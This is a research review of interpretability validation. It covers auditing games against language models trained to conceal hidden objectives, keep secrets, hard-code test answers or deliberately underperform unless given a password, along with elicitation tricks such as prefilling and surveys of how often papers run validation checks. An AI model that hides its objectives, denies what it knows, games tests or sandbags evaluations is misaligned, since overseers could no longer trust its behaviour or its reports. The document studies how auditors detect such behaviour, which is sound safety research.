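Most later auditing games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that grades answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high grades for their own sake, using documents that described this behaviour, and then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According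 to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of them found it.

SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which latents were active. This is evidence that SAEs can help in a blind search, but it doesn't show how much they added, because a team with several techniques might have succeeded without SAEs. The researchers couldn't repeat the game without the SAE, since the teams now knew the answer. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same model to agents, language models that use tools and work independently. An agent can start afresh as many times as the researchers like.

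### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it:

- Three models each give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- Two models answer as though the user were a woman, or a man in the second version, but deny knowing the user's gender.
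- One model follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refuses to decode them.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It knew what type of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, sometimes with a tool's output. One tool was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the tokens they would predict if that layer were the last. Another listed the audited model's most distinctive SAE latents. On ordinary requests, the auditor was more successful in most settings with either tool than with the text alone.

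Cywiński and colleagues also extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before they were trained to hold a secret. This information didn't help the auditor, except for a small gain with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. This control rules out the possibility that extra text of any kind improves the guesses.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, simple tricks worked best. In prefilling, the researchers write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. They can also make the model write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may not apply. Both tricks succeeded more than 90% of the time with gender and the coded instructions, although a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. The interpretability tools helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model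 can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret is often missing from its activations. Nearly every method failed on the secret words, though prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

### Fifty-six models to audit

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test cases, 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, flattery, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or chat transcripts demonstrating it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One used only examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the other also penalised confessions.

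The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set-up it could only chat with the model, and in each of the other 12 it also had one tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. With ten guesses, an agent could name a common fault such as flattery by luck, but the agent without a tool also had ten. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and set-up. The table gives some of the results.

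| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| User messages with a helper | The target writes the user's next message in many situations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues many answers that the helper has begun | 51.6% |
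| Summaries of automated test conversations | The agent reads the most worrying of several hundred conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent often ignored them or used them badly.

The five tools that read or edit activations were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles (a kind of activation verbaliser). On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from transcripts and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by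 about 3.5 to 4 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism whenever a user discussed a specific law on AI. The agent uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat alone. Adding SAEs raised the number to 8, because latents about regulation and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two helper tools.

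Another model was trained to hard-code the answers to programming tests. The SAE showed latents labelled with the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A low score can therefore mean that the agent failed to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such evidence better.

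Text completion's lead also comes partly from how the researchers trained the models. A model trained on thousands of documents describing its own fault tends to produce similar documents when it continues plain text. Text completion succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on document-trained models, but its gains on transcript-trained models were modest. On the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and had the stronger protection, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse.

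### When the model explains itself

A tool can seem to reveal something hidden that the auditor could have learned by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and control for it with 720 small models designed for the purpose. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information, following a planted rule that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to cite a false one, and the rest learned only to make the decision.

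An agent sees ten cases with the model's decisions and has to predict its decisions on 90 more. Let $D$ be those ten cases, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$\text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The mutual information on the right measures how much information the tool adds about the decision beyond what the predictor already has. For an ideal predictor, the tool can't help if this value is zero, and can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points if it is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits). A real agent may still gain from a tool that only draws its attention to something it overlooked in the answers.

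When the models explained themselves truthfully, questioning them matched or beat every interpretability tool. When their explanations were false or missing, gradient-based scores for each piece of information raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and a circuit-tracing method did not reliably improve it. Zhong and colleagues found that the outputs of these tools mostly reflected which information was present, whether or not the model's rule used it. For example, a latent for horsepower can be active on every car, even when the model decides by price alone.

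### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means giving an already trained model some further training, and they use data devoted almost entirely to the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argued that this makes the behaviour much too easy to find. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens:

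$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is 10,000. They then converted these averages into tokens, and added the averages to the model's activations to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the averages produced words such as "culinary", although the passages were unrelated to food.

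The tests covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to name the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. Grade 2 roughly means the agent found the general topic, and grades 4 and 5 require specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
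| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces from narrow training come from overfitting, since every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme and a model can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they reset the activations to their original value along the average difference only. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if they had been representing the theme even in unrelated text. The third had changed so much in training that the result was unclear.

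The agent did just as well when it compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training. The traces of the planted behaviour were therefore stronger than those of ordinary chat training, even though chat training changes a model's behaviour much more.

### Remedies and what they cost

The main remedy Minder and colleagues tested was mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten about the behaviour weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially the small Llama model. Using fewer fine-tuning samples had the same drawback, and suppressing the theme's direction during training helped little.

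The objection changed at least one published result. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word and gender models without unrelated data, which made the interpretability tools look unrealistically good on the secret words. For the revised version, they trained on at least ten times as many unrelated samples as samples that introduce the secret.

Mixing was a less dependable remedy in experiments by Szablewski and colleagues. They produced 61 models by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

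The training method mattered much more. Quirks were among the hardest to find in models that learned them during normal chat training, from modified versions of the original data. They were also hard to find in copies, which are new models trained on the answers of a model with the quirk. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in copies of such models. The researchers suggest that copies learn from ordinary-looking answers and so don't pick up the odd style of artificial training data. The ranking of training methods also differed between quirks and between the two base models, but it barely changed when the researchers shuffled the training data. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should use many training methods and make sure the models show a behaviour equally often.

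Narrow training can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned only to decide had dropped to about 86% of the original model's chat quality. Their written reasoning was also easy to tell from the original's. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers undid much of the damage. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule in the models whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). With so few models and several training methods, the correlation could partly reflect another effect of the training.

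The remedy of Wang and colleagues is to average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

With a $q$ of 1, the model keeps the full behaviour and all the damage to its original abilities. Lower values weaken the behaviour and recover those abilities. They recommend checking general knowledge, chat quality and naturalness as well as the strength of the behaviour, and list *AuditBench* among the works that report only the strength of the behaviour. This is a little unfair to *AuditBench*, because its appendix also checks how well the models still follow instructions.

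These results undermine the argument in *Pando* that its models are a favourable case, and that tools that fail on them are therefore unlikely to work in a real audit. If the training damaged the models, the damage may have caused some of the failures. Using a single training method can bias the result in either direction, and researchers can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

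### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) bears most directly on whether a tool's success carries over to ordinary traits. The researchers ran models on real user conversations, looked for surprising answers and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, when asked to explain a program, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

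They built a prediction task from thousands of such experiments. An agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. The claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by at most 15. Some agents could also use activation oracles, SAEs, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation.

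Agents given any of the tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation. This was true for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it remained true after another model had optimised the prompts and settings overnight. The tools influenced the agents' answers, but made them worse about as often as better. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour.

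Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with auditing games, where the same kinds of tool had helped. But the two tests differ in more than whether the behaviour was planted. In a game the auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, so a latent that only points to a topic can be enough, whereas here the agent already sees the behaviour and has to work out its cause. The experiment also excluded steering and activation patching, since an agent that could intervene might simply measure the answer instead of predicting it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current tools for reading activations add little to explaining everyday answers, but not that they would fail to discover an ordinary trait nobody had noticed. Running the same prediction task on models with planted behaviours would show how much of the difference comes from the planting.

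### When there may be nothing to find

In most of these games the auditor knows that the model has a hidden behaviour, which is rarely true of a real audit. Taylor, Black and colleagues addressed this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by including innocent models. They gave a team of auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The innocent models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to look suspicious.

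The auditors misjudged most of the models and wrongly flagged some that were not underperforming. Probes for deception correctly identified one of the underperforming models, but the planted habits also triggered them, so the auditors didn't know when to trust them. The most useful method was training a model on correct answers to test questions, which restored the hidden ability even with a single example. This sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming, and they warn that success under those conditions is weak evidence of what the auditors could have achieved.

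The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran this exercise with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Anthropic also ran the 2025 game, and its researchers contributed to *AuditBench*, the secret-keeping models and the study of ordinary behaviour. Marks is an author of all five works, so this evidence comes largely from one group of collaborators. The published exercises test methods on models made for the purpose. They don't show that a laboratory requires such a test before it uses a tool to audit a model for release. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had no access to a model's activations before release, so mainly the developer could use tools that need activations.

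### Overturned claims that the test could catch

Auditing games are a good way to test claims that a tool helps people find problems. When researchers ranked SAE designs by reconstruction and readable latents, many hoped that progress on these measures would make SAEs useful for such work. A benchmark like *AuditBench* would probably have shown early on that this progress was not enough, since its SAEs had readable labels but helped little. If researchers included the original model as a control, the benchmark could also catch a method that ignores the weights, as guided backpropagation largely does, because the method's output would be nearly the same before and after fine-tuning.

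Auditing games mostly cannot test claims about mechanisms. An auditor who uses latents to find a model's hidden bias against AI regulation has not shown that the model uses those latents, since even a wrongly labelled latent can help if its label suggests the right question. Auditing games also cannot show whether a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the kind of ablation.

A tool can also succeed on a planted behaviour for the wrong reason. The sleeper agent probe is an example, because many other directions also separated the triggered inputs.

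## How often the checks are used

No one seems to have published a count of how often papers follow any single validation norm, such as rerunning a saliency method on a randomised model. The available studies measure broader practices, such as whether a paper mentions a faithfulness test or states its assumptions. Their samples and coding methods differ too much to compare their percentages.

### Evaluations that papers claim to run

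The largest sample, 617 papers, comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They searched the abstracts of papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then kept the papers that were mainly about explaining models. It also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether the paper claims to run experiments that validate the faithfulness of its explanations.

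The text gives the years as 2023 and 2024, but the results table also has a column for ICLR 2025. Researchers submitted those papers in autumn 2024, so the whole sample predates SAEBench and AxBench.

To check Gemini, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. The 25 answers also covered 20 different questions, so the check hardly tests Gemini's accuracy on the question about faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues stress that they used the language model only to record what papers claim, not to judge whether the claims are true.

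On average, 56% of the papers claimed a faithfulness evaluation. Between the two years covered, the share rose from 49% to 52% at NeurIPS but fell from 58% to 53% at ICML and from 63% to 61% at ICLR, so there is no sign of a general increase. In smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, the share was 62% at CVPR (computer vision) and 55% at ACL (language processing).

The 56% figure combines different tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues list three for saliency maps: randomising the model, altering the parts of the input that a map marks as important, and retraining the model without those parts. They point out that a method can pass some of these tests and fail others. A paper that only alters pixels counts the same as one that runs Adebayo and colleagues' model randomisation test.

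The sample also includes many papers that may not need such a test. Gemini classified about half the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, meaning people can read the model's rules directly. The rate among papers that explain ordinary neural networks could therefore be higher than 56%, but the survey doesn't break down the answers by type of paper.

An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues (2023), which Moshkovitz and colleagues cite, found that one in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence. That review used a different sample and addressed a different question, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether practice has improved.

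### What users of explanations report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people who had worked with explanation methods. Of these, 34 had applied such methods to models that weren't interpretable by construction. About 71% of the 34 worked in academia and 18% in industry. Each described one recent project and could choose several answers to each question. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

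| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Didn't check, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 | 14.7% |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure | 3 | 8.8% |

The last two rows together give the 23.5% who either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

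The "sanity checks" in this table differ from the randomised-model tests that Adebayo and colleagues called sanity checks. A doctor who checks whether a map highlights the lung rather than the edge of the scan could choose this answer. Guided backpropagation might well pass such a check even though it hardly uses the network's weights. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge, the most common answer, has the same weakness.

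### Whether papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They borrow this standard from econometrics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an outcome state the assumptions under which their data support the claim. One such assumption is that treating one person doesn't affect another person's outcome.

Lin and Liu checked whether the papers used a measured effect in place of the assumptions behind a causal claim, a problem they summarize as "Validation is not identification". For SAEs, one such assumption is that there is a single correct dictionary and that the SAE found it. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same data. About a third of the larger SAE's latents captured something absent from the smaller one. According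 to Lin and Liu, earlier SAE papers had relied on the assumption without stating it.

In Lin and Liu's first audit, one coder read ten papers they had picked by hand, including the indirect-object circuit paper and the one behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. None had a section dedicated to its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers presented a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions, and three did so partly. The other two papers, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation and identification separate.

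The audit doesn't measure whether papers ran checks. It lists the 2023 SAE paper by Bricken and colleagues as having no test that could have refuted its claim, although they compared a trained transformer with a random one. It gives the same rating to the circuit-finding paper by Conmy and colleagues, who tested their method on compiled models with known circuits.

For the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 contains a dedicated section on assumptions. An abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section, so this result was almost guaranteed. The result of zero out of ten is better evidence, because the first coder searched the main text.

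The two coders often disagreed. Lin and Liu measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and $P_e$ is the share expected if they had assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers. Chance would have produced about 42% agreement, so kappa was only 0.26. They differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure. A later recoding of the same 30 records agreed even less with the original ratings (kappa 0.08).

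Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as support for their proposal, since clear statements of assumptions would be easy to code. But it could also mean that the coding rules were unclear.

Under the stricter way of resolving disagreements, all six SAE papers made the substitution, compared with two of seven papers on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published critiques of patching have made its users more careful. If so, this would be rare evidence that overturned claims changed practice. But seven papers is a small sample, and some of them may be the critiques.

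Lin and Liu say that the audits support their position but don't estimate how common the problem is. The papers were not a random sample, so the result of zero out of ten would not be an estimate for the field even if every paper had been coded correctly.

### Findings that rest on an intervention

*Modelpedia* (2026), a searchable catalogue of findings about existing AI models, gives a rough idea of how often researchers intervene on a model. It covers 972 papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and 2025, selected by a keyword score that added points for terms such as "activation patching" and subtracted them for phrases such as "we propose". A language model extracted 1,026 findings from these papers. A second language model confirmed all the findings, but disagreed with about 20% of the records on the central measurement behind the finding.

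The catalogue labels a finding interventional if researchers changed something in the model and the output changed significantly, and correlational if they compared measurements without changing anything inside the model. Most findings in the analysis, which draws mostly on ICLR 2025, were correlational, but the text doesn't give the exact share. There were almost no interventional findings for closed models such as GPT-4, because outsiders usually can't edit their activations or weights.

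The developers find the reliance on correlation concerning, but the catalogue covers findings about models in general, and correlation is enough to support some of them. For example, comparing GPT-4's ratings with human ratings is enough to support the finding that GPT-4, when it compares other models' answers, prefers style over accuracy much as human raters do. The catalogue also excludes findings about models that researchers trained themselves, which leaves out most test cases with planted mechanisms. A finding labelled interventional has not necessarily passed a check, since a patch that works through a dormant pathway would also count.

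### Rerunning the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether AI agents could check interpretability research by running its code. They used a sample of 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published result, and in another ten, an agent had explored an open question. Human researchers wrote the other ten.

The evaluating agent, which Bai and colleagues built on Anthropic's Claude Code, fills in a checklist for each project. It checks whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the same results when rerun, and whether the finding holds for new data or a new model. The researchers ran every evaluation three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs. Three of the researchers also completed the checklist by hand, with one person per project.

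More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The agent agreed with the human judges on over 80% of items. It found 67 of the 87 failures the judges had found, and 51 they hadn't. Agreement dropped to about 45% for versions of the agent that could only read the report or could not run the code.

These failure rates don't describe published interpretability research, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects. The rules were also strict. One failed item in one run counted as a failure, and the items included minor faults such as repeated blocks of code. The agent that reran the code also made mistakes, occasionally altering code it was supposed to copy unchanged.

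Individual cases are more informative. One AI-generated project claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions, although ablating this circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating a random one. Another concluded that its results strongly supported its account of the indirect-object task, even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. One human-written project was missing the code for probing and robustness experiments reported in its paper. A survey based on what papers claim would correctly count the first project as having compared its circuit with a random one, but would miss that the comparison contradicted the conclusion.

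### Norms without a count

None of these studies counts how often researchers use a particular norm. The table lists the nearest evidence for each.

| Norm | Nearest evidence | Why it isn't a count |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a randomised model | 56% of papers claim some faithfulness test | Many other tests qualify |
| SAE with frozen random parts | A few papers that cite or discuss it | Researchers only proposed it in February 2026 |
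| Control task for a probe | Recommendations in guides | Guides don't show what papers do |
| Comparison of ablations | Seven papers that Miller and colleagues compared | The comparison shows how tests differ, not how many papers run several |
| SAEBench and AxBench | Individual papers that use them | The large survey ends before their release |
| Planted mechanism | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's remark that nearly all papers on SAE designs use synthetic data | They give examples but no tally |
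| Model with a hidden behaviour | Published auditing games | Nobody has listed the tools that skipped such a test |

Citation counts don't measure how often researchers run a check, because a paper can cite a check without running it. For instance, Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the tests by Adebayo and colleagues as a good example of a falsifiable experiment, but they don't evaluate any saliency method.

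Their survey method could produce a real count with a few changes. Researchers could add a question for each norm, ask it only about papers the norm applies to, and check a few dozen answers per question by hand. An agent like the one Bai and colleagues built could then check whether the published code contains the experiment.

### What the checklists ask for

The most comprehensive proposal is the five-step protocol in the survey by Barez and colleagues:

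1. Define the model, the layers, the behaviour and what counts as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or a supervised probe.
3. Apply the method with different random seeds and settings.
4. Score the result on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.
5. Report all five scores, along with failures and comparisons with the baselines.

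For a steering vector, stability means its effect persists across steering strengths, seeds and paraphrased prompts. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, that results depend on the task, and that scoring all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies.

Their example baselines don't include a randomised copy of the model, which Lan and colleagues do ask for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 paper on methods that score the parts of an input, asks researchers to report at least one of the two tests by Adebayo and colleagues, along with one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. However, researchers can then pick whichever test gives the more flattering result. Guided backpropagation, for example, did slightly better on the test with shuffled labels than on the one with random weights.

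The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues has five criteria: a precise definition, falsifiable claims, a faithfulness test, a concrete application and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They accept that perhaps no single paper will meet all five. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* requires interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It gives the example of a neuron in a translation model that seems to detect doctors. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron may be detecting men instead, and telling the two apart requires data with female doctors or with men who are not doctors.

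The next table compares some of these recommendations with the nearest figures on practice.

| Recommendation | Nearest figure |
|---|---|
| Define formally what an explanation is | 11% of papers claim to |
| Test faithfulness | 56% of papers claim to |
| Compare with baselines | 74% of papers claim to compare with existing methods |
| Evaluate with people | 11% of papers claim a user study |
| State the assumptions behind causal claims in a dedicated section | 0 of 10 hand-picked papers |
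| Rerun on a randomised model | None |
| Repeat with several seeds | None |

The 74% probably overstates how many papers follow the third recommendation, because it includes comparisons with other complex methods. Random directions or a simple probe would be a more useful baseline for many claims.

Lan and colleagues argue that the community should develop its guidelines on a shared online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and partial findings. Anyone could propose a guideline and debate the evidence for it. They point to precedents such as MIAME, a standard for what biologists must report about gene-expression experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. They have not yet tested whether enough people would take part.

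These recommendations are not fully independent, because their sources share authors. Fazl Barez and Lan co-wrote the survey with the five-step protocol. Barez also co-wrote the paper by Lan and colleagues and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*.

It is unclear whether any conference or journal requires these checks. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their disclosure rules to existing submission checklists, which suggests that the checklists don't yet include them. Bai and colleagues note that leading machine learning conferences already ask about statistical significance and the reproducibility of main results. A paper could satisfy both requirements with a saliency method that ignores the network's weights, since its maps would be reproducible.

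### Why use is uneven

None of these studies collected researchers' reasons for skipping a particular check, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The closest evidence comes from the survey of 34 people, who explained why they had chosen an explanation method. Of these, 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% popularity, and 29% rigorous research. If people choose checks the same way, they will run the ones that come with the software they already use. This is an argument for toolkits such as Quantus, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends for computing its measures.

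In the same survey, 44% said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% said they hadn't known which method to choose. Lan and colleagues add that much of the practical advice on interpretability is scattered across blog posts, social media threads and chat servers, where newcomers have trouble finding it.

The time and resources that checks need are another obstacle. Of the 34 respondents, 29% had struggled with the computing power or data their methods needed. The human judges in the study by Bai and colleagues took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three for human-written code. The agent usually took less than 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human-written ones, which could make such checks more common. But a lack of time or resources can't explain why anyone would skip the least demanding checks, such as comparing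 a saliency map with one from a randomised copy of the network.

Career incentives may matter more. Lan and colleagues argue that checking existing work brings little prestige, while researchers face deadlines to publish new papers. In the survey of 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, which is consistent with this argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

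Some researchers resist fixed standards because they think the field is too young and rules would discourage new ideas. For this reason, Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. Others argue that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language, though they worry that a required section on assumptions could become boilerplate.

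Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a third objection, that methods came before theory in deep learning and could do so in interpretability too. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy, while interpretability has no such measure. SAEBench and AxBench tried to supply one for particular uses, but they came too late to affect the papers in the survey.
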